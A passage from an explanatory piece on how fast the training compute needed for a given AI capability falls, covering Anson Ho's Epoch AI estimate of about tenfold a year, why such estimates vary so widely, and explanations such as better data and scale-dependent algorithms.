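The close match is partly luck, since all three estimates are uncertain, and it is unclear from the passage whether the 4 includes hardware. But on this reading the number is plausible. Double counting occurs only when someone multiplies it by the growth in training compute, which already includes cheaper chips and better utilization.

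### Estimates from 2 to 50 times a year

Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives a much higher rate than his 2024 paper. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this one covers training after the initial stage of text prediction. Ho calls it "software progress", but his definition counts only operations saved through better algorithms or data, so it still leaves out faster kernels and better parallelism, which save time but not operations.

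The range is wide partly because few models have both known training compute and comparable test scores. Simple comparisons between models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, a year's gain would be a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

Statistical models avoid such extremes but need strong assumptions. The 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

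A rate of 10 a year is also hard to explain through new algorithms alone. It would imply a million-fold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose design is not radically different. Ho suggests two main explanations:

- Better data, including text that larger models write or that developers select for particular tasks. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself.
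- Gains from older algorithms that grow with scale, as in the comparison of transformers and LSTMs.

Ho isn't sure that these add up to a factor of 10. Capabilities kept improving over the previous year even though training compute grew little. Scale can't explain that improvement, so better data seems the likelier cause.

These ranges are far too wide for the contribution of systems engineering to be calculated by subtraction. Utilization growth of 1.1 times a year compounds to 1.6 times over five years, while the top of the range for operations saved in a single year is 25 times the bottom.
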